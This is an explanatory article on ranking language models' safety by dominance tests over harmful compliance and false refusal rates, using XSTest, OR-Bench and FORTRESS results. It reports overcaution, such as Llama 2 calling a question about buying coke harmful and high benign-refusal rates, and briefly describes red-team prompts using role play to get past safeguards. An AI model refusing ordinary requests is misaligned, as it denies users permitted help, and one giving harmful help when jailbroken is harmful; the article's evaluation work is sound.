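# Dominance tests for ranking the safety of language models on harmful and benign prompts

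## What is being compared when one model is called safer than another?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request, known as a prompt. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train their models to refuse certain prompts, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe or a script for defrauding pensioners. To test this training, researchers send a model a fixed list of prompts, called a benchmark, and count how often it refuses or complies. A claim that one model is "safer" than another is often based on such a count. This narrow sense of "safer" covers how a model handles requests, but not other concerns such as whether it states falsehoods or oversteps its instructions when it works as an agent.

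Even in this narrow sense, a model can err either by giving harmful help when asked or by refusing a harmless request. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give an example of the second error in *XSTEST*. When they asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request.

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts on which a model gives the harmful help requested. The false refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses. Lower is better for both. Suppose testers send two models the same 200 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones. Model A gives harmful help 10 times (5%) and refuses 50 benign prompts (20%). Model B gives harmful help 30 times (15%) and refuses 10 benign prompts (4%). Someone who looks only at harmful compliance will call A safer, while someone who looks only at false refusals will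 prefer B.

Some responses to harmful prompts are neither refusals nor harmful, so the harmful compliance rate can't be found by counting every response that isn't a refusal. For example, a model asked to argue for something hateful might instead explain what's wrong with the idea. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore classify every response as a refusal, safe compliance, or unsafe compliance, and count only the last as harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports compliance rates that are generally higher than harmfulness rates, because models often give safe answers without refusing.

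### Why one rate misleads

A program that refused every prompt would have a harmful compliance rate of zero, which no model could beat, but a false refusal rate of 100%. Röttger and colleagues call such a model "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". A program that complied with every prompt would have a false refusal rate of zero and a harmful compliance rate of 100%. Real models can come close to these extremes. The original Llama 2 fully complied with none of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest but fully refused 38% of the safe ones.

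Merging the two sides into one overall refusal rate can give very different models the same score. In the 450-prompt example, a model that refuses 100 of the 200 harmful prompts and 125 of the 250 benign ones has refused half of all prompts, and so has a model that refuses all 200 harmful prompts and 25 benign ones. The first model refuses harmful and benign prompts at the same rate, while the second is close to what most developers want. Real models can also do badly on both sides. Airavata, one of 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas audited, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still produced unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones.

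A safety test needs both harmful and benign prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses both to distinguish a model that has become better at refusing harmful requests from one that has started refusing more requests of every kind.

### Three ways to build a paired prompt set

The useful benign prompts are the ones that look a bit dangerous. Hardly any model would refuse ordinary requests for pasta recipes and cover letters, so with those prompts every false refusal rate would be near zero. A paired prompt set has a harmful side and a benign side on similar topics or in similar wording. The matching can be one-to-one, where each harmful prompt has its own benign partner, or at category level, where the two sides share only a list of headings such as privacy or violence.

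XSTest is the oldest and smallest of the three sets described here. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, that sound like ones a model should refuse. Some use a word with an innocent second meaning, as in killing a Python process (stopping a running computer program). Others are about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or James Bond's social security number. The researchers then edited each safe question as little as possible to make it clearly unsafe, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. In six of the types, each safe question has its own unsafe version, which gives 150 unsafe questions. In the other four, which cover discrimination and privacy, two safe questions share each unsafe one, which adds 50 for a total of 200.

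The researchers read the answers themselves and labelled each one as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might be a lecture on why killing time is wrong, followed by tips for passing the time at an airport. Llama 2's false refusal rate is 38% if only full refusals count, and 59.6% if partial refusals count too.

XSTest has become less useful for comparing models. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, already answered nearly all of the safe questions properly. On the unsafe side, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that almost every model on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, passed almost every item, so the unsafe half now reveals little about which models are safer. Röttger and colleagues included that half mainly as a check on the safe half, not to rank models by safety.

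Handwriting prompts is slow, and Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *OR-Bench*, passed the job to language models. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 toxic "seed" prompts in each of ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and deception.
2. The same model rewrote each seed into five prompts that should be harmless but still sound suspect. A question about how to break into a house, for instance, became a plea from someone who has lost their keys and needs to get inside their own home.
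3. Three other models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on whether each rewrite was really harmless. Because these moderators sometimes reacted to a single word like "illegal", a rejected prompt got a second chance: an unmoderated model answered it, and if the moderators found the answer safe, the prompt went back in.

This produced 80,000 benign prompts. The toxic set contains about 600 prompts that the filter rejected. A toxic prompt in OR-Bench therefore has no matching benign prompt, and only the ten category labels connect the two sets. The harm measure is also looser than the definition above, since any direct attempt to answer a toxic prompt counts as accepting it.

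Newer models refuse few of the 80,000 benign prompts, so Cui and colleagues also made a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three large models had refused. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models whose refusals were used to pick the hard prompts, refuses 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard subset. A false refusal rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which benign prompts were used. Cui and colleagues say that the full set is closer to normal use.

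The third design goes back to human writers. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI had experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points, write 500 adversarial prompts. These prompts use tricks such as role play to get past a model's safeguards. They cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. For each one, the same expert also wrote a benign prompt on a similar topic. One adversarial prompt, for example, is a request to retell the 1950 Brink's robbery in Boston with current technology, including how the robbers disable modern security systems. The matching benign prompt is a request for only an account of the robbery.

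FORTRESS also measures harm by degree. Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it names specific chemical precursors for explosives. Three models act as judges, and the harm score is the percentage of questions that get a majority "yes". A response that gets two out of five scores 40. The average over all prompts, called the average risk score, is related to the harmful compliance rate but differs from it, because an average of 20 could come from a fifth of the responses being as harmful as possible or from all of them being slightly harmful. The over-refusal score is the percentage of the 500 benign prompts that a model refuses, which is the same as the false refusal rate.

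A paired set of harmful and benign prompts helps only if people use both halves. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by their harm score alone and shows the over-refusal score in brackets. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) runs the 500 adversarial prompts but not their benign counterparts.

### What pairing controls for

Pairing mostly controls for topic and vocabulary. If the harmful prompts are about killing and the benign ones are about gardening, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "kill" would appear to work well. On XSTest, the same filter would block questions about killing a Python process as well as questions about killing a person, which would raise its false refusal rate. Röttger and colleagues suspect that many false refusals have roughly this cause, with models reacting to certain words instead of the whole sentence. *Safety for Whom?* (2026)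 applies pairing to prompts about political events, keeping the named event and changing only what the user wants, from a factual explanation to a piece of advocacy.

One-to-one matching allows closer comparisons than category-level matching. With XSTest, a researcher can check within a single pair whether changing the target from a process to a person changed the reply. With OR-Bench, a researcher can only compare averages, such as the average on benign privacy prompts with the average on toxic privacy prompts, and those prompts may concern different things. The mix of categories also differs, because the hard subset leans towards illegal activity and privacy while the toxic prompts are spread more evenly.

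A shared topic still leaves other differences. The two Brink's prompts differ in length and complexity as well as in intent, so a model that balked at long, elaborate requests would get some credit for caution. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show what tighter control involves. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, in which the task stays the same and the target protein changes, for instance from a human protein to a bacterial toxin. They then checked that prompt lengths did not differ significantly between the risk levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. (Their riskiest level is research that could be misused, so a refusal there isn't always the right answer, and the set doesn't give a harmful compliance rate in the sense used here.)

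No amount of matching settles whether a "benign" prompt really is benign, and this seems to me the weakest spot in the larger sets.

One of Cui and colleagues' sample benign prompts is a request for misleading information about marginalized communities "that I should be aware of". Declining it counts as a false refusal, though many people would agree with the refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that under 2% of their benign prompts are actually toxic. In *ORFuzz* (2025), human raters classified as toxic about half of the OR-Bench prompts they saw. Half is probably too high as an error rate, since the raters were close to evenly split on about a third of the prompts, but the gap between the two estimates is still too large to ignore.

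The choice of prompts can also favour some models over others. The FORTRESS red teamers developed their attacks by probing existing models, and an attack tuned on one model may work better on related models than on others. Knight and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to spread the disadvantage evenly, developing about a fifth of the prompts against each of four big developers' models and a fifth against other developers' models. The hard subset of OR-Bench has the same problem with benign prompts.

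A safety test evaluates a model in a particular setup. Many chat products add a system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's words. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%, and the model still did not fully comply with any of the unsafe prompts. A fair comparison therefore needs the same test prompts, the same grading method and a stated setup for each model.

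Each model has two numbers, so deciding which of two models is safer requires a rule for comparing them on both. The dominance test is a strict rule, under which one model is safer than another only if it gives harmful help less often and refuses harmless requests no more often.

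## When does one model dominate another, and why are some pairs left unranked?

Let h(A) stand for model A's harmful compliance rate and f(A) for its false refusal rate. Model A safety-dominates model B if both of these are true:

- h(A) < h(B), so A gives harmful help less often than B
- f(A) ≤ f(B), so A refuses harmless requests no more often than B

The harm condition is strict because a model that gives harmful help exactly as often as another isn't safer. The refusal condition allows a tie because it is there only to rule out a model that gets its low harm rate by refusing more of everything, and a model that ties on refusals hasn't done that.

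Pareto dominance treats the two rates alike. A Pareto-dominates B if it is no worse on either rate and better on at least one, meaning that h(A) ≤ h(B) and f(A) ≤ f(B), with at least one inequality strict. This is the usual definition in multi-objective optimisation, where several quantities are optimised at once. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2002), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, state it for quantities to be minimised, which suits error rates. They also define a stricter relation, under which A must be better on every quantity.

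If one model is better than another on both rates, it also safety-dominates the other, and if it safety-dominates the other, it also Pareto-dominates it. The three relations can differ only when the two models tie on one of the rates.

### What happens when two models tie

The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas contains ties on each rate. The table below uses their results on OR-Bench. (The number before the "B" in a model's name is roughly its size, in billions of adjustable parameters.)

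| Comparison | Harmful compliance (%) | False refusals (%) | Better on both? | Safety dominance? | Pareto dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B over Llama-3-8B | 0.16 against 0.30 | 0.80 against 11.12 | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B over DeepSeek-R1-7B | 4.36 against 29.71 | 0.26 against 0.26 | no | yes | yes |
| Qwen-2.5-32B over Falcon3-7B | 0.00 against 0.00 | 0.17 against 9.47 | no | no | yes |

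Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-7B refuse the same share of benign prompts, to two decimals, but Llama-3.3-70B gives harmful help far less often, so it seems right to call it safer. Neither Qwen-2.5-32B nor Falcon3-7B gave any harmful help, but Falcon3-7B refused nearly a tenth of the benign prompts. Most people would rather use Qwen-2.5-32B, and it Pareto-dominates Falcon3-7B. Calling it safer would be wrong, though, because the two did equally well on the harmful prompts.

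Cautious models often tie on harmful compliance because the rate can't go below zero. Five models in the audit have a harmful compliance rate of 0.00% on this benchmark. Safety dominance leaves all ten pairs of these models unranked, while Pareto dominance ranks them by benign refusal rate, from Qwen-2.5-32B at the top, which refuses 0.17% of benign prompts, to Llama-2-7B at the bottom, which refuses 10.38%.

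No model can safety-dominate the program that refuses every prompt, but any model that also gives no harmful help and answers even one benign prompt Pareto-dominates it. Safety dominance is the right test for a claim that one model is safer than another, but Pareto dominance works better for drawing up a shortlist because it can remove a model that is harmless but useless.

### Why dominance never runs in a circle

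To put models in order, a relation has to be irreflexive and transitive. Irreflexive means that no model dominates itself, and transitive means that if A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. Safety dominance has both properties, and the proof is a few lines long.

For A to safety-dominate itself, h(A) would have to be smaller than h(A), which is impossible. So the relation is irreflexive.

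Suppose A safety-dominates B and B safety-dominates C. Then h(A) < h(B) < h(C) and f(A) ≤ f(B) ≤ f(C), so A safety-dominates C. The relation is therefore transitive.

Together the two properties rule out cycles. If A dominated B and B dominated A, transitivity would make A dominate itself, which the other property forbids. The same argument applies to longer cycles. A relation with both properties is a strict partial order, where "partial" means that some pairs may have no order. Pareto dominance is also a strict partial order, because the same chain of inequalities works with ≤ on both rates, and a strict inequality at either step carries over to the comparison of A with C.

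Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) discusses a family of rules for comparing classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. These rules, in the spirit of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, count the criteria on which each classifier does better. Suppose someone compared language models A, B and C this way on three kinds of harm, and the order from best to worst was A, B, C on fraud; B, C, A on weapons; and C, A, B on privacy. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three harms, so the models can't be ranked. A dominance test can leave models unranked too, but it can't produce a cycle like this one.

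Transitivity also makes some comparisons unnecessary. If Qwen-2.5-7B dominates Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3-8B dominates a third model, then Qwen-2.5-7B dominates the third model too. This inference does not hold if the first comparison uses XSTest and the second uses OR-Bench, because Llama-3-8B then has a different pair of rates in each. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing a language model that blocks comparisons between values from different contexts. The system also computes Pareto sets (the models that no other model dominates) over the qualities it measures.

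### Five models and ten pairs

The following five models come from the same audit, again with their OR-Bench rates.

| Model | False refusal rate (%) | Harmful compliance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |

The five models form ten pairs. Al Hasan and Biswas don't count how many of these pairs show dominance, so the dominance results here come from comparing each pair's rates in their table.

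Five pairs are ranked. Qwen and Falcon3 each dominate Llama and Airavata, and Llama dominates Airavata. In each pair, the dominant model has strictly lower rates on both harmful and benign prompts, so safety dominance and Pareto dominance agree.

The other five pairs are incomparable because each model is better on one rate and worse on the other. In one pair, Falcon3 gave no harmful help and Qwen gave a little, but Falcon3 refused about twelve times as many benign prompts. Qwen's 0.16% is about one harmful answer in some 650 toxic prompts, so this result is fragile. The remaining four pairs all include DeepSeek, which refused the fewest benign prompts but gave harmful help most often. It is therefore incomparable even with Airavata, which did badly on both rates.

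A Hasse diagram shows which models dominate others and which pairs are unranked. It places each model above those it dominates. A line connects two models if the upper one dominates the lower one and no third model ranks between them.

```
Qwen-2.5-7B     Falcon3-7B     DeepSeek-R1-7B
          \     /
         Llama-3-8B
              |
         Airavata-7B
```

One model dominates another if a path in the diagram leads only downward from the first to the second. Qwen and Airavata have no direct line between them because the path through Llama already shows that Qwen dominates Airavata. Two models with no downward path between them are unranked, and their relative height on the page has no meaning. DeepSeek, for example, could be drawn at the bottom instead of the top without changing any rankings.

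Of the 120 possible orders of the five models, ten agree with the diagram. Qwen and Falcon3 must both come above Llama, and Llama must come above Airavata, which leaves two possible orders for those four. DeepSeek can take any of five places in either order. Mathematicians call the ten resulting rankings the diagram's linear extensions. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise uses a single Hasse diagram to represent a whole set of possible rankings of language models, so the reader doesn't have to go through them one by one. This becomes more useful as the number of models grows, since eight models already have 40,320 possible orders.

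The ten rankings include two familiar ones, by harmful compliance alone and by false refusals alone. From best to worst, the first is Falcon3, Qwen, Llama, Airavata, DeepSeek, and the second is DeepSeek, Qwen, Falcon3, Llama, Airavata. When there are no ties, one model dominates another exactly when it ranks higher in both lists, and two models are incomparable when the lists disagree about their order. DeepSeek is last in the first list and first in the second, so it is incomparable with every other model.

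The frontier consists of the models that no other model in the comparison Pareto-dominates, which here are Qwen, Falcon3 and DeepSeek. Every comparison has at least one model on its frontier. To see why, suppose a search starts at any model and keeps moving to one that dominates the current model. Dominance never runs in a circle, so the search can't return to a model it has left. Since the number of models is finite, the search must eventually stop at a model that no other model dominates. From Airavata, for example, it might go to Llama and then to Qwen.

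A model can be on the frontier and still be unsafe. DeepSeek gave harmful help on almost 30% of the toxic prompts, and it is on the frontier only because it refuses fewer benign prompts than any of the other four models. A model with the single lowest rate of either harmful help or benign refusals is always on the frontier, however badly it does on the other measure.

### Unranked does not mean equally safe

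Safety dominance can leave two models unranked in three cases: they are incomparable, they have identical rates of harm and false refusals, or they tie on harm but differ on false refusals, as Qwen-2.5-32B and Falcon3-7B do. Only models with identical rates are equal in any strong sense.

Incomparable models are not necessarily equally safe, because incomparability, unlike equality, is not transitive. In the example, DeepSeek is incomparable with both Qwen and Llama. If "incomparable" meant "equally safe", Qwen and Llama would each be as safe as DeepSeek and therefore as safe as each other, but Qwen dominates Llama.

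Philosophers call this pattern the Small Improvement Argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which also seems wrong. So the careers are not equally good either. In the safety example, Llama corresponds to the legal career, DeepSeek to the musical one, and Qwen to the improved legal career.

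Some philosophers reject the argument because they think one career is better and people don't know enough to tell which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", so in some cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Ruth Chang, who named the argument, thinks it shows that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

Most of this dispute is about how to interpret the hard judgement that the improved legal career is still not better than the musical one. The dominance test needs only arithmetic. Qwen refuses 0.80% of benign prompts and DeepSeek refuses 0.26%, so Qwen fails the refusal condition and doesn't dominate DeepSeek. This proves that Llama and DeepSeek are neither ordered nor equal under the test, but it doesn't prove that nobody could ever decide between them. Many people would say that Llama is plainly safer,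 because DeepSeek gives harmful help about a hundred times as often. That view is consistent with the test, but it relies on a judgement about how many false refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, which the test doesn't include.

The same three models show that no single safety score can reproduce the test's results. Suppose a score s satisfied s(A) > s(B) exactly when A safety-dominates B. Neither Qwen nor DeepSeek dominates the other, so their scores would have to be equal. The same is true of DeepSeek and Llama. Qwen and Llama would then also have equal scores, but Qwen dominates Llama and needs a higher one, so no such score exists. A score can easily put every dominating model above the models it dominates, but it must then also rank some pairs that the test leaves unranked. Zitzler and colleagues prove a related result, that no single number assigned to each set of solutions can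 determine whether one set is better than another.

A partial order is therefore different from a ranking with ties, such as a race result, where two runners who tie stand in the same relation to everyone else. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) separates the two cases in training data for language models, where a model writes eight responses to each coding task. Some groups of eight form a ranking with ties. Others are "genuinely partial", because they contain two responses with different test results and neither dominates the other. Groups in which the results differed but no response dominated any other were rare, at most about 1%. Safety comparisons can easily produce such a group. If Llama and Airavata are removed from the example, none of the three remaining models dominates another.

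### What a new model changes

Whether model A dominates model B depends only on the two rates of each model. Adding or removing other models therefore does not change the result for that pair, as long as the prompts and grading stay the same.

Many ranking methods lack this property. Jansen and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, when researchers order classifiers by combining their ranks, adding more classifiers can change the order of those already there. The same thing can happen in the five-model example. Suppose we rank only Llama, Airavata and DeepSeek on each rate and average the two ranks. Llama is first on harm and second on false refusals, for an average of 1.5. DeepSeek is third and first, for an average of 2, so Llama ranks higher. When we add Qwen and Falcon3, Llama drops to third on harm and fourth on false refusals, for an average of 3.5. DeepSeek drops to fifth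 on harm but stays first on false refusals, for an average of 3, so it now ranks above Llama even though neither model's behaviour has changed.

A reversal like this can't happen when one model dominates the other. If A dominates B, A ranks at least as well as B on each rate, whichever other models are included, so its average rank can't be worse. Only incomparable pairs can reverse, because the rates don't settle their order and the averaging rule does. Jansen and colleagues conclude that researchers should combine criteria only when the problem itself suggests how, and otherwise accept that some pairs stay incomparable.

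The frontier depends on which models are compared. Suppose Qwen-2.5-32B, which refuses 0.17% of benign prompts and gave no harmful help, joins the original five. It is better on both rates than Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama, Airavata and DeepSeek, so it safety-dominates all four. It ties with Falcon3 on harm and refuses less, so it Pareto-dominates Falcon3 without safety-dominating it. Qwen-2.5-32B therefore replaces all three earlier frontier models and is the only one on the frontier. The verdicts on the ten original pairs don't change. For instance, DeepSeek and Qwen-2.5-7B are still incomparable, although Qwen-2.5-32B dominates both.

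Whether a model is on the frontier depends on which models are compared. Adding a model can push others off the frontier but never bring one back, because any model that was already dominated still is. Removing a model can put others back on the frontier. For example, a developer who leaves Qwen-2.5-32B out of a chart can truthfully show DeepSeek-R1-7B on the frontier.

Whether Falcon3 is on the frontier depends on the definition. Al Hasan and Biswas include a model if no other model has both a lower false refusal rate and a lower harmful compliance rate. Falcon3 qualifies because its harmful compliance rate is zero, and no model can have a lower one. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, use the same strict rule to compare language models on skills such as coding and mathematics, partly because ties make their statistical guarantees harder to obtain. They also argue that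 a user may care only about a skill on which two models tie. Such a user has no performance reason to discard either model and can choose by price or availability.

That argument is reasonable for someone who wants a coding assistant and doesn't care about mathematics. It is weaker for safety tests, because under the strict rule a program that refuses every prompt would be on the frontier of every comparison. Under the Pareto rule, Qwen-2.5-32B is enough to remove that program from the frontier.

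## What does a dominance verdict say about the cost of errors?

Whether Llama-3-8B is safer than DeepSeek-R1-7B depends on how many false refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and people disagree about that number. When one model dominates another, its errors cost no more than the other model's, whatever the number is. To prove this, we need a formula for the cost of a model's errors.

Let p be the share of harmful prompts among all the prompts a model receives in use, so that 1 − p is the share of benign ones. Let H be the cost of one harmful answer and F the cost of one false refusal. The expected cost of model A per prompt is:

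Cost(A) = p × H × h(A) + (1 − p) × F × f(A)

The first term covers harmful prompts. A prompt is harmful with probability p, the model then gives harmful help with probability h(A), and each harmful answer costs H. The second term covers benign prompts in the same way. Correct responses cost nothing, and F includes the value of the answer the user didn't get.

### The proof

The claim is that A costs no more than B under every p from 0 to 1 and every non-negative H and F exactly when h(A) ≤ h(B) and f(A) ≤ f(B). Subtracting one cost from the other gives:

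Cost(B) − Cost(A) = pH × [h(B) − h(A)] + (1 − p)F × [f(B) − f(A)]

If A is no worse than B on either rate, neither bracket is negative. The numbers in front of the brackets aren't negative either, so the difference can't be negative, and the cost of A's errors is no higher than the cost of B's.

Now suppose A's cost is no higher than B's for every choice of p, H and F. When p = 1 and H = 1, B's cost minus A's is h(B) − h(A), so h(A) can't be larger than h(B). When p = 0 and F = 1, the difference is f(B) − f(A), so f(A) can't be larger than f(B).

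The result doesn't depend on unrealistic cases, such as a service that receives only harmful prompts. If A has the higher harmful compliance rate, then even with p fixed at 1% and F at any positive number, A costs more than B once H is large enough, because the extra cost of A's harmful answers grows without limit as H rises. If A has the higher false refusal rate, raising F has the same effect.

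The same subtraction shows how the two kinds of dominance differ. A safety-dominates B exactly when A has a strictly lower cost under every weighting that counts harmful answers, even if it ignores false refusals. A Pareto-dominates B exactly when A has a strictly lower cost under every weighting that counts both errors. Qwen-2.5-32B and Falcon3-7B tie on harm, so someone who doesn't mind false refusals has no reason to prefer Qwen-2.5-32B.

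The table below applies the formula to three older models, using the rates that Cui and colleagues report for the toxic prompts and the hard benign prompts in OR-Bench. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 3.5% of the toxic prompts and refused 12.7% of the benign ones. The rates were 7.9% and 38.4% for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 3.0% and 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The costs are for 100 prompts, one of them harmful, with a false refusal costing 1.

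| Cost of one harmful answer | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 38.1 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 16.1 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| 10,000 | 362.6 | 828.0 | 343.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo safety-dominates GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it has a lower error cost in every row and would in any row added to the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is incomparable with both. It has the highest error cost of the three in the first two rows and the lowest in the last.

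### Refusals as alarms

The same formula is used to compare programs that detect fraud or disease. Such a program has a true positive rate, the share of real cases that set off its alarm, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that do. If a harmful prompt is a real case and withholding harmful help is an alarm, a language model's true positive rate is 1 − h and its false positive rate is f. (The match is slightly loose, because a safe answer to a harmful prompt counts as an alarm here even though it isn't a refusal.)

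Provost and Fawcett use the formula in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* because the people who build such programs rarely know p, H or F precisely. The amount of fraud and the cost of investigating it change from month to month, for example, so the program that was cheapest last year may not be cheapest now.

Error rates are usually plotted on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. One model dominates another if its point lies above and to the left of the other's. A model that complies with everything is in the bottom left corner, one that refuses everything is in the top right, and models that refuse at random lie on the diagonal between them. None of these models dominates another, because refusing more prompts at random lowers one error rate by exactly as much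 as it raises the other.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a model handles correctly, treats H and F as equal. They usually aren't. In Provost and Fawcett's example, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse. Accuracy is also misleading when one kind of prompt is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a program that complies with everything is right 99.9% of the time.

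Their work also shows that a model may not have the lowest cost under any choice of costs, even if no single rival dominates it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an example among the 32 models in OR-Bench. It has a lower cost than GPT-4 Turbo only if the weight on harm, pH, is more than about 62 times the weight on refusals, (1 − p)F. It has a lower cost than Llama 2 7B, which complied with 0.4% of toxic prompts and refused 87.4% of the hard benign ones, only if that ratio is less than about 17. No weighting meets both conditions.

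Mixing models gives another way to see this. Suppose a company sends a random 70% of prompts to GPT-4 Turbo and the rest to Llama 2 7B. The mixture has a harmful compliance rate of about 2.6% and a false refusal rate of about 35%, so it dominates Claude 3.5 Sonnet although neither of its parts does. (GPT-4 Turbo helped decide which OR-Bench prompts counted as benign, which may flatter it.)

### Ranking only where every weighting agrees

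Economists have the same problem when they compare how well people live. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) defines a "dominance partial ordering", in which a life with more of at least one valuable thing, and no less of any other, has the higher standard of living. The same reasoning applies to harmful answers and false refusals, except that fewer is better. When each of two lives has more of something than the other, dominance doesn't rank them. Sen argues that ranking them also requires reasons for how much each thing matters.

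That argument doesn't have to produce exact weights. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) uses the example of Nero burning Rome. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, though nobody can measure each person's gain or loss exactly. This isn't a case of dominance, because Nero gained something. The judgement is secure because every reasonable way of weighing one person against another leads to it.

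The general method, called the intersection approach, starts with a set of admissible weightings, meaning those a reasonable person could hold, and ranks one option above another only if every admissible weighting does. The cost theorem shows that dominance is the special case in which every non-negative weighting is admissible. *Value Driven Multidimensional Welfare Analysis* (Argyris, 2023) describes the trade-off for comparisons of whole populations. A single index ranks everyone, but its results can depend heavily on the formula and weights. Dominance methods avoid this by looking for rankings that hold across a set of formulas. Jansen and colleagues take a similar approach to classifiers, ranking one above another only if its expected score is at least as high under every scoring function that fits what is known about the quality measures.

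Ruling out some weightings lets the method rank more pairs. Suppose everyone agrees that the weight on harm is at least k times the weight on refusals, for some number k. Then A costs no more than B under every admissible weighting exactly when both of these are true:

- h(A) ≤ h(B)
- k × h(A) + f(A) ≤ k × h(B) + f(B)

These conditions compare the two models under the two most extreme admissible weightings, one that counts only harm and one that counts harm exactly k times as much as refusals. Every other admissible weighting is a blend of these two, so if A's weighted error is no higher than the other model's under both, it is no higher under all of them. When k is 0, the conditions reduce to A being no worse on either rate.

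In the five-model example from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, dominance left five of the ten pairs unranked. Setting k = 1 settles three of them, ranking Qwen-2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama-3-8B above DeepSeek. The sum for Llama, for instance, is 0.30 + 11.12 = 11.42, against 29.71 + 0.26 = 29.97 for DeepSeek. Falcon3 and Qwen are still unranked against each other, as are Airavata and DeepSeek. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, k = 1 means that a harmful answer is at least 99 times as bad as a false refusal. Many people would accept that without being able to name an exact figure.

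### What the guarantee assumes

Sen observes that people who dispute this kind of reasoning in economics usually object to the list of things being compared, not to the step from "better on some and worse on none" to "better". Similarly, someone who thinks A is worse than B, even though both of A's error rates are lower, must believe either that something else matters or that errors counted in the same rate differ in ways that matter.

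The formula uses the same H for every harmful answer. One toxic prompt in OR-Bench asks for a tutorial on making a tear gas grenade, and another asks for discreet ways to have public sex. Complying with either counts as one error, though few people would call the two equally bad. Counting them equally can affect a verdict. On the overall rates that Cui and colleagues report, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o safety-dominates Google's Gemma 7B. It complied with 14.0% of toxic prompts, against 14.5% for Gemma, and refused 13.0% of hard benign ones, against 26.3%. But it complied with 61.6% of the toxic prompts about sex, against 10.1% for Gemma. Someone who thinks those are the most harmful prompts could reasonably prefer Gemma.

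False refusals also differ in how much they matter. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe questions in XSTest, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues call such questions contrived and think real users are less likely to ask them than to ask how to kill a Python process. Without that type of question, GPT-4's false refusal rate falls from 6.4% to 1.3%.

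The test prompts must also resemble the ones people send. The guarantee holds for any mix of harmful and benign prompts, so a tester doesn't need to know how common harmful requests are, but it doesn't hold if people send different kinds of benign prompts from those in the test. In Cui and colleagues' results, Llama 3 8B complied with 5.0% of toxic prompts and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 5.3%. Llama also refused fewer of the full set of 80,000 benign prompts (6.8% against 34.7%), so it safety-dominates GPT-3.5. On the hard subset, Llama refused more than GPT-3.5 (69.3% against 57.4%), so the two are incomparable.

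A less obvious assumption is that p, H and F are the same for both models. A harmful answer from a more capable model may be more useful to a criminal, which would raise that model's H. A model known to be lax may attract more people with harmful requests, which would raise its p. In either case, a model could have lower error rates on both harmful and benign prompts and still do more damage.

The cost of errors doesn't have to be proportional to their number, however. The hundredth harmful answer may do more damage than the first, because by then the public has lost trust in the product. As long as a rise in either error rate never lowers the cost, the errors of a model that is no worse on either rate still cost no more than the other model's.

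### Is the test too strict?

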